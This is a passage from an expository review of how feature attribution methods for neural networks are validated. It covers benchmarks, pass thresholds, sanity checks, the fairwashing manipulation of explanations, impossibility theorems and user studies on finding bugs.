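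The paper's wide range of test cases, which is meant to neutralize the bias from removing pixels, cannot cancel a bias that all the cases share. Picard and colleagues proved that replacing features with zeros favours input times gradient and Integrated Gradients, the top two methods in the table. If Meta-Rank replaces removed pixels with zeros or values close to zero, the leaderboard may partly reflect that choice.

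LATEC provides some independent support for the top of the list. Of the six methods that appear in both benchmarks, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT also have the best mean ranks for faithfulness on photographs in LATEC. The benchmarks disagree about how well rankings carry over to other networks and datasets. In LATEC, they usually do, probably because it averages over many metrics, which smooths out differences that remain visible when Meta-Rank compares single cases.

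### Choosing the predictor by its maps

In genomics, researchers often want to learn from the maps and are free to choose the predictor. Majdandzic and colleagues trained 390 networks to recognize artificial DNA sequences containing particular short patterns, called motifs. They then compared the gradient maps of the 327 networks that reached an AUROC of 0.97, meaning they scored a random positive sequence above a random negative one 97% of the time.

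Because the motifs were planted, their positions were known. The clarity of each network's attribution map could therefore be measured by dividing the average score at the motif positions by the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere. This ratio varied widely among the 327 networks and did not correlate with predictive performance, so an accurate network did not necessarily produce a clear map.

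Real DNA has no planted answers, so they needed a measure that works without them. They take the highest-scoring positions in each map and count the six-letter sequences found there. If $p_i$ is the share of sequence $i$ at those positions and $q_i$ is its share in the whole dataset, the measure is

$$\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The measure is zero if sequences are as common at high-scoring positions as they are overall, and it grows as the high scores concentrate on a few recurring sequences. With four sequences that are equally common overall, shares of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) at the high-scoring positions give 0.45. The team calls this measure consistency, but unlike consistency in Co-12, it concerns patterns that recur across different inputs.

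On the artificial data, networks with higher values generally had clearer maps. The team then compared 26 networks trained on real measurements of how accessible DNA is in human cells. The networks that predicted best did not have the most consistent maps, but some that predicted nearly as well had clearer ones.

Choosing a network this way has drawbacks. Majdandzic and colleagues point out that a network that has learned a few motifs well can score higher than one that has learned many. The measure would also give a higher score to a network that relies on a recurring artefact in the data. And choosing a different network doesn't help someone who has to explain a predictor already in use, because a clearer map of another network doesn't show how theirs works.

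### Validation in stages

In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) argue that genomics still relies on anecdotes to judge explanations. They used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers and checked a sample of 100 by hand, with 98% agreement. Of the 3,575 papers, 86% used only one explanation method, nearly half judged the results by eye, and fewer than 3% tested them in a laboratory.

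They also tested five attribution methods on three genomic models that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA. No two methods had an average rank correlation above 0.37. For the protein CTCF, which has a long and distinctive binding motif, all five methods located the motif fairly well. For SP1 and TBP, which bind in regions with an unusual overall composition, the methods almost always missed the motif.

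The failures on SP1 and TBP are hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues suspect that background composition distorts the explanations, but the models may use composition instead of the motif, in which case a correct map would not highlight the motif either. All five methods had poor deletion scores on these two proteins, possibly because none of them found what the models use, or because the evidence is spread so widely that removing a few letters has little effect.

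They propose to validate explanations in three stages, so that the expensive tests come last:

1. Apply at least three different kinds of method, measure how well they agree, and compare them with random scores on all the test data.
2. Run removal tests and sanity checks, and compare the maps with biological databases.
3. Test a random selection of the explanations in the laboratory, with controls and with targets registered in advance.

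If the methods strongly disagree or do little better than random scores in the first stage, the researcher should stop. Zhou and colleagues give no threshold for strong disagreement. The comparison with random scores is a good screen, but disagreement between methods is a poor one. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only between methods that share the same baseline and the same definition of a missing feature, because otherwise the methods measure different things. A strict limit on disagreement might have stopped the work on CTCF, where all five methods were useful.

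### Published pass marks

Several papers do give numerical thresholds, but for different things.

| Source | What has to pass | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Majdandzic and colleagues | The predictor | AUROC of 0.97 |
| *Disentangling Visual Transformers* | The map after randomizing weights | Rank correlation below 0.5 |
| Sarpong and Commey, in an example | The attribution after randomizing weights | Cosine similarity below 0.1 |
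| Zhang and colleagues | The map on a hand-set network | F1 of 0.5 |
| Tomsett and colleagues, citing common practice | The metric | Alpha of 0.65 |

None of these thresholds is an agreed standard for attribution maps. The two for weight randomization use different similarity measures, so the same map can pass one and fail the other. None of the thresholds comes with an estimate of how many good methods it would reject or how many bad ones it would accept.

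Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items that a paper should report, and leave the choice of thresholds open. Seven of the items specify what the scores mean and how the researcher computed them, including the model output, the features, the baseline and the random seeds. The other three concern evidence:

- the result of at least one of the two randomization tests
- at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
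- the known weaknesses of the method that apply to the case

They offer the checklist as a proposal, not an established standard. It would make screening easier, because readers could apply their own thresholds to the reported results. But a single line can leave out too much. In their example, SHAP passed the weight test on a model built from decision trees, with a cosine similarity below 0.1 between its original scores and those under random weights. Decision trees have split points and output values instead of layers of weights, so a reader would need to know what was randomized.

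Until standards exist, a tester can use controls to set thresholds. Random attributions and an edge detector show what score a method can get without using the predictor, and repeated runs on an unchanged predictor show how much the score varies by chance. The tester should fix the threshold before looking at the candidates, since it would otherwise be easy to choose one that a favoured candidate passes.

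## Whether passing the checks is enough

Researchers disagree about how far a developer can trust an attribution method's maps once the method, paired with a particular predictor, has met every threshold the tester set in advance.

The most modest view is that checks serve only as an easy way to reject methods. Zhang and colleagues hold this view, as do Binder and colleagues, who warn against choosing methods by a single criterion. Others, such as Nauta and colleagues and Sarpong and Commey, recommend a varied set of checks and count each pass as further support. None of them claims that passing every check proves a map correct.

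Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, argue instead that researchers should first define the task an attribution is for, then look for the method that does that task best. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, take a similar view. They regard an explanation as a statistic that summarizes a complicated function. A statistic such as an average can be correct but answer the wrong question, and they complain that papers hardly discuss which human question an explanation answers.

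### A random generator that passes

A deliberately useless method shows how little some passes mean. It works in three steps:

1. Write the network's weights, the pixel values and the number of the class in one long string.
2. Turn the string into a single number with a hash function, which gives an unrelated number if anything in the string changes.
3. Use that number as the seed of a random-number generator, and draw one score per pixel.

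A generator that gives pixels random scores, using a seed fixed by the model, the picture and the class, passes these checks even though its scores are unrelated to what any pixel does. Randomizing even one weight changes the seed, so the new map is unrelated to the old one. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the rank correlation between two such maps has a standard deviation of only 0.0045 around zero, so the generator gets a nearly perfect score in the weight test. It also passes the label test, because a network trained on shuffled labels has different weights. It gives a new map for each class, and its repeatability is perfect because running it again with the same model, picture and class returns exactly the same map.

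Other checks catch it:

| Check | What happens |
|---|---|
| Continuity | Changing one pixel slightly gives an unrelated map |
| Implementation invariance | Reordering the hidden units changes the map but not the function |
| Efficient MPRT | The entropy is about the same before and after randomization, which counts as no change |
| Planted feature | The feature gets no more credit than its share of the picture |
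| Single deletion | The scores don't match the changes in the output |
| Incremental deletion | The curve is no better than for random removal |

A cheat could fix the first two failures. Leaving the picture out of the seed makes the map perfectly stable. Seeding with the network's outputs on a fixed set of pictures, instead of its weights, makes the order of the hidden units irrelevant. Adding the same amount to every score can also make the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, as completeness requires.

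None of this helps the program pass a removal test. In the linear example with three features, three of the six possible orders have a better deletion area than the random average, so one good result could easily be chance. To do well reliably, the program would have to determine how the predictor's output changes when features are removed, and its scores would then contain information about the predictor.

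The number of checks a method passes matters less than what those checks require. The weight, label, class and repeatability checks only require the map to change or stay the same when it should. A method can pass all four without any information about what the features do.

### Manipulated models

In the generator example, the fault is in the attribution method. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, keep the method fixed and change the predictor instead. They prove that any classifier can be replaced by another that gives the same outputs on all the data but almost completely different attribution maps, which the manipulator can choose.

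The proof assumes that real data fill only a thin slice of the space of possible inputs. Training determines how the output changes along that slice but not in the other directions, which make up most of a gradient map. If the data have $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$ and the scores are suitably scaled, the mean squared difference between the manipulated map and the chosen one is at most $d/D$. For small colour pictures with 3,072 values and data of 30 dimensions, this bound is less than 0.01.

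Their loan example shows the trick with simple numbers. A bank scores applicants by $0.9 \times \text{gender} + 0.1 \times \text{income}$, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, so the model discriminates heavily against women. The bank then adds the tax each applicant paid, which is always 0.4 times income. For every real applicant, $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax}$ is zero, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without affecting any decision. For a woman with an income of 1, input times gradient gives these scores:

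| Feature | Value | Original model | Manipulated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | −1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Income | 1 | 0.1 | 400.1 |
| Tax | 0.4 | 0 | −400 |
| Total | | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Gender's share of the absolute scores falls from 90% to about 0.1%.

A removal test with zeros would support the misleading map. Setting tax to zero raises the output by 400, exactly as its score implies. The map is correct in the sense that the manipulated function is very sensitive to tax when income stays fixed. But no real applicant can change one without the other. Removing income and tax together changes the output by only 0.1, compared with 0.9 for gender. Adding the scores of the two financial features also shows that their combined effect is small.

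For images, Anders and colleagues trained the manipulated network $\tilde g$ to minimize

$$\sum_i \lVert g(x_i) - \tilde g(x_i)\rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_i \lVert h_{\tilde g}(x_i) - h^t\rVert^2 ,$$

where $g$ is the original network, $h_{\tilde g}$ is the map of the new one, $h^t$ is the map they wanted and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two aims. The map they wanted was a picture of the number 42. On photographs, clothes and digits, the resulting maps had a structural similarity (SSIM) of about 0.8 with that picture, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%. One manipulated network fooled the gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients at once.

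Such a network would probably pass many checks. The 42 is stored in the trained weights, so it should disappear when a tester randomizes them or retrains on shuffled labels. The map is the same on every run and hardly changes with the input, so its continuity looks excellent. Implementation invariance does not apply, because the two networks differ on inputs outside the data. Explaining another class might expose the manipulation by producing the same 42, unless the manipulator had trained the network to produce a different picture for each class. A removal test might also expose it, but only if the replacements look like real data.

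To fix this, Anders and colleagues keep only the part of the gradient that points along the data. In the loan example, this gives (0.90, 0.09, 0.03) for both models, so gender ranks first again. Real images require estimating the directions along the data, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10. The projected maps were much harder to manipulate, even when the attacker knew about the projection.

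The argument also applies to models that nobody has sabotaged. If training doesn't constrain the gradient in most directions, then much of an ordinary gradient map is arbitrary. Anders and colleagues found that projected maps were less noisy.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who wants to know how a prediction would respond to a change in one feature, such as whether a higher credit score would help a loan applicant. Their theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies both completeness, in the sense used for Integrated Gradients, and linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both properties.

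The theorem also assumes that the baseline extends beyond the small neighbourhood the user asks about, and that the model class, such as ordinary ReLU networks, is rich enough for its models to vary freely outside that neighbourhood.

The problem appears even in a model $f$ with one feature. If the input is 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness allows only one score, $f(1) - f(0)$.

| Model | Score | Slope at 1 |
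|---|---|---|
| $f(z) = z$ | 1 | 1 |
| $f(z) = \min(3z,\ 2 - z)$ | 1 | −1 |
| $f(z) = \lvert z - \tfrac12 \rvert$ | 0 | 1 |

The first two models have the same score, but raising the feature helps in one and hurts in the other. In the third, the score is zero although the output is changing.

Now suppose the user has some rule for deciding from the score whether the model is rising or falling. The rule has to treat the first two models alike. If it answers "rising" with probability $p$, it is right about the first with probability $p$ and about the second with probability $1-p$. The two always add up to 1, just as they do for someone who tosses a coin. This is what "no better than random guessing" means in the theorem:

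$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 ,$$

where each term is the probability of a correct answer for the worst model of its kind. The theorem extends this to any number of features, and to any pair of behaviours that the model class allows.

Bilodeau's theorem is about what users can't infer from SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which satisfy both of its requirements. Sarpong and Commey are therefore wrong to summarize it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem applies to one finished model, while a separate result by Caraker and colleagues concerns a single ranking for many retrained models.

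A worst case could be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages. For the models $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, they state that the sign of a complete score disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. This result requires a baseline with a mean of zero, a condition missing from the published statement. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline value of 0.8, which meets the published conditions, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time.

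Their experiments are better evidence. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well attribution methods could tell whether increasing a single feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image result is weaker evidence because the questions were about single pixels, and people normally look at regions.

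### Replies to the theorems

A defender of Integrated Gradients can answer that the method was never meant to predict the effects of small changes. In the first two models, a score of 1 is the correct difference between the prediction and its value at the baseline. Similarly, an investment's contribution to total savings is different from the value of an extra dollar. The defender is right, but has conceded that the scores don't predict the effects of small changes, and people do use them for that. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

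Most attribution methods recover a linear model exactly, and the gradient is reliable for questions about sufficiently small changes to the input, so the theorem is not an argument against attribution in general.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose that users define the question and then put it to the model directly, by changing the input and reading the output. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect any effect of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ random trials, the method never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

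$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n .$$

For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five trials give a detection rate of 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and ten features need about 20,000 trials for a detection rate above 90%. The user also has to know which features to ask about.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more broadly whether an explanation tells people anything substantial that they did not already know. They point out that an explanation can be faithful and stable but trivial. Their test takes all the functions that fit the prediction and keeps those that also fit the explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original set, measured by how well the functions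 in each set can fit random labels.

By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if all we know is that the model is differentiable, because functions with the same slope at one point can differ almost arbitrarily a tiny distance away. The gradient becomes informative if the developer also guarantees that the slope changes slowly. For example, if the curvature is at most 1, the output at a distance of 0.1 is within 0.005 of the gradient's linear prediction. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones.

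Günther and colleagues conclude that current methods are unsuitable for meeting the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act unless developers supply such extra information. This conclusion seems reasonable for a loan applicant who receives one explanation and cannot query the model. It applies less to developers, who can compute thousands of maps and test them against the model.

### Finding bugs with attribution maps

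Debugging is one of the most common intended uses of attribution. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) planted four kinds of bug in image classifiers and tested whether attribution maps revealed them.

In the test of the first bug, every bird appeared in front of the same sky and every dog in front of the same bamboo forest. The trained network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned to use the background as a shortcut. The maps from 15 methods were then compared with two reference maps using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity. The first reference assigned all attribution to the background. Against it, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but squared SmoothGrad scored 0.06 and VarGrad 0.08. The second reference adjusted the first using each method's own map of the empty background, and the methods scored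 between 0.78 and 0.98 against it. VarGrad had the best score on this second reference, so its result depends almost entirely on which reference is used.

The other three bugs gave less encouraging results:

- **Wrong labels.** They flipped 10% of the training labels. The map of a mislabelled picture had an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99 with the map from a model that had learned the correct label. This may not be the methods' fault, since a network could use the same parts of a dog whichever label it has memorized.
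- **Reset weights.** This is the weight randomization test under another name, and guided backpropagation and several relatives failed it again.
- **Unfamiliar inputs.** They gave pictures of clothes to a network trained on digits. The gradient map had an SSIM of 0.70 with the map from the right network, although the rank correlation was 0.001. A developer who judged by eye could easily have missed the problem.

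They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw the pictures, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale. These are the median ratings:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

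Participants rejected the mislabelled model more firmly, but mainly because its predictions were wrong. They also relied on the predictions when judging models with the reset and unfamiliar-input bugs. When the predictions looked fine and only the maps could reveal the bug, they were unsure. Adebayo and colleagues note that the task may have encouraged participants to rely on predictions, since people can often judge a prediction about a dog without help.

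### Signals that nobody suspected

The researchers in the background experiment knew where to look, but a developer usually doesn't. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) therefore tests whether maps reveal a shortcut the user has not thought of.

The experiments used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each case, one class of training pictures contained an added signal, which was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. A model counted as flawed if adding the signal to other pictures made it switch to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time. The table gives average SSIM for the tag on hand X-rays.

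| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model, tagged picture, with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model, tagged picture, with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Flawed and normal model, both on an untagged picture | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The second row shows that the maps highlight the tag even when the model ignores it, so the scores in the first row alone don't establish success. The difference between the two rows would be more useful to a developer. For the gradient, it is only 0.09. On the dog photographs its difference is negative, with a higher score for the model that ignored the tag.

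Guided backpropagation, which failed the weight randomization test, has a difference of 0.20 on hand X-rays, about the same as Integrated Gradients. It has the largest difference of the four methods on knees (0.13) and dogs (0.07). The weight randomization test was therefore a poor predictor of which method would do best at this task.

The third row represents a developer who has only ordinary pictures. Guided backpropagation gives similar maps for both models, so it would not alert the developer to the flaw. Adebayo and colleagues conclude the same about the other three methods, but this is harder to justify because they describe an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, which means the maps did change. The study lacks a comparison between two normal models, which would show how much change to expect anyway. A developer with only the flawed model would also have nothing to compare it with.

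The stronger evidence comes from their study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Only some participants learned of possible shortcuts in advance. The study included one attribution method, SmoothGrad. It also included TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on concepts the user names, and a method that lists influential training pictures. The table gives participants' median willingness to recommend the flawed model, on a scale from 1 to 5.

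| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people a little more cautious, but only those who had been warned and used TCAV rejected the model. The students who saw the wolf and husky maps did much better, but snow fills a large part of a picture, and many of them had suspected that the model relied on it before they saw the maps.

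These results are awkward for every position. Someone who suspects the tag can paste it onto other X-rays and see whether the predictions change, which is how the researchers identified the flawed models. This direct test is more convincing than any map, as Bilodeau and colleagues would expect, but it only works once someone knows what to test. Attribution might have helped people work that out, but in this study it mostly didn't.

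### Predicting the effect of an intervention

A more direct test is to change a feature and check whether its score predicted the effect. The result can depend on how the developer trained the predictor. In a 2023 workshop paper, *Identifying regularization schemes that make feature attributions faithful*, Adebayo, Stanton and colleagues trained networks to recognize a short pattern planted in protein sequences. They measured what share of the top-scoring positions belonged to the pattern. In one task, an ordinary network's gradient map scored 0.41. Adding noise to the training inputs raised this to 0.81, and training on inputs designed to fool the network raised it to 0.99. Integrated Gradients scored between 0.85 and 0.89 in all three cases. The paper also reports 0.12 for the gradient on ordinary networks, which is hard to reconcile with 0.41, but the gradient did much worse on ordinary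 networks by either figure.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, ran the test inside a language model, GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal activations into 32,768 features. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on these features to tell positive from negative film reviews, and explained the probe with SHAP and other methods. Finally, they increased 116 of the features one at a time and measured how far GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word shifted. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores for the features and these shifts. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

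| Probe | Scores | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, input times gradient | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Small network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Small network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Small network | Input times gradient | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Three methods share the first row because they are the same calculation on a linear model. The paper counts them separately, so its four significant results for the linear probe amount to two distinct results. On the small network, the three methods agreed with each other far better (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects. This shows why agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are correct.

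The low correlations don't show that SHAP failed. The SHAP values are exact for the linear probe, so they are correct about the probe by definition, but the effects come from GPT-2, which may not use the features in the same way.

The averaging also explains part of the result. The score of feature $j$ is its weight times the difference between its average in 2,000 test reviews and its average in 100 training reviews. Both sets are random samples of the same data, so the difference is close to zero and its sign is mostly due to chance. As expected, these scores can't predict direction, while the raw weights can. Scores for single sentences predicted direction better than the averages, but still weakly (correlations of about 0.1).

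Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew which change had caused the shift in sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause, the scores identified the affected features fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only emotional word, the AUROC was 0.52. A method that is good at finding evidence in a text may therefore be poor at detecting that evidence was removed.

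Researchers can run a similar test in biology by simulating a system whose causes they know. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) simulated 128 genes that regulate each other and trained a model to predict what happens when one of them is disturbed. They then compared LRP scores with the true network of regulation, using models with random weights as controls. Their conclusions depended strongly on the baseline, the controls and the biological reference. The model's overall error (0.86) was also larger than the error from always predicting the average disturbed cell (0.61), so a mismatch with the true network could come from the model rather than from LRP. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues still treat attribution as a useful diagnostic because it revealed patterns that accuracy figures did not.

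### The case for checking anyway

These results don't make a failed check less informative, because passing is necessary whatever the user's task. The weight test also checks whether a method could help with one practical task, detecting weights that were reset by accident.

Testing for usefulness also has weaknesses. Participants in the debugging study often ignored the maps and relied on the model's predictions, so their success or failure is weak evidence of how useful the maps are. And an explanation can help people for the wrong reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a classifier that highlights punctuation whenever it is wrong, which would help users spot its errors without showing how it reached its predictions.

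Some evidence also suggests that checks can predict usefulness. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) compared its own faithfulness tests with a debugging task on a model that had learned a known shortcut. A smoothed, squared version of Integrated Gradients beat the plain version in the faithfulness tests, and the paper reports that it was also more promising for finding the shortcut. This result covers only one bug, but it supports the opposite conclusion from the guided backpropagation result.

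Passing several checks is stronger evidence that a method is good if the checks are independent. Suppose a developer thinks a method has a 50% chance of being good, and suppose good methods pass every check while bad ones pass any given check half the time. One pass raises the probability that the method is good to 67%, and three independent passes raise it to 89%. If the three checks always give the same result, passing all three raises it only to 67%.

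The figures are invented, but the seeded generator shows that the problem is real, because it passes the weight, label and class checks just by changing its seed. Replacing two of those checks with a removal test on realistic inputs and a planted-feature test would exclude far more bad methods. The results will sometimes conflict, as metrics often do, and the developer then has to decide which check is closest to the intended use.
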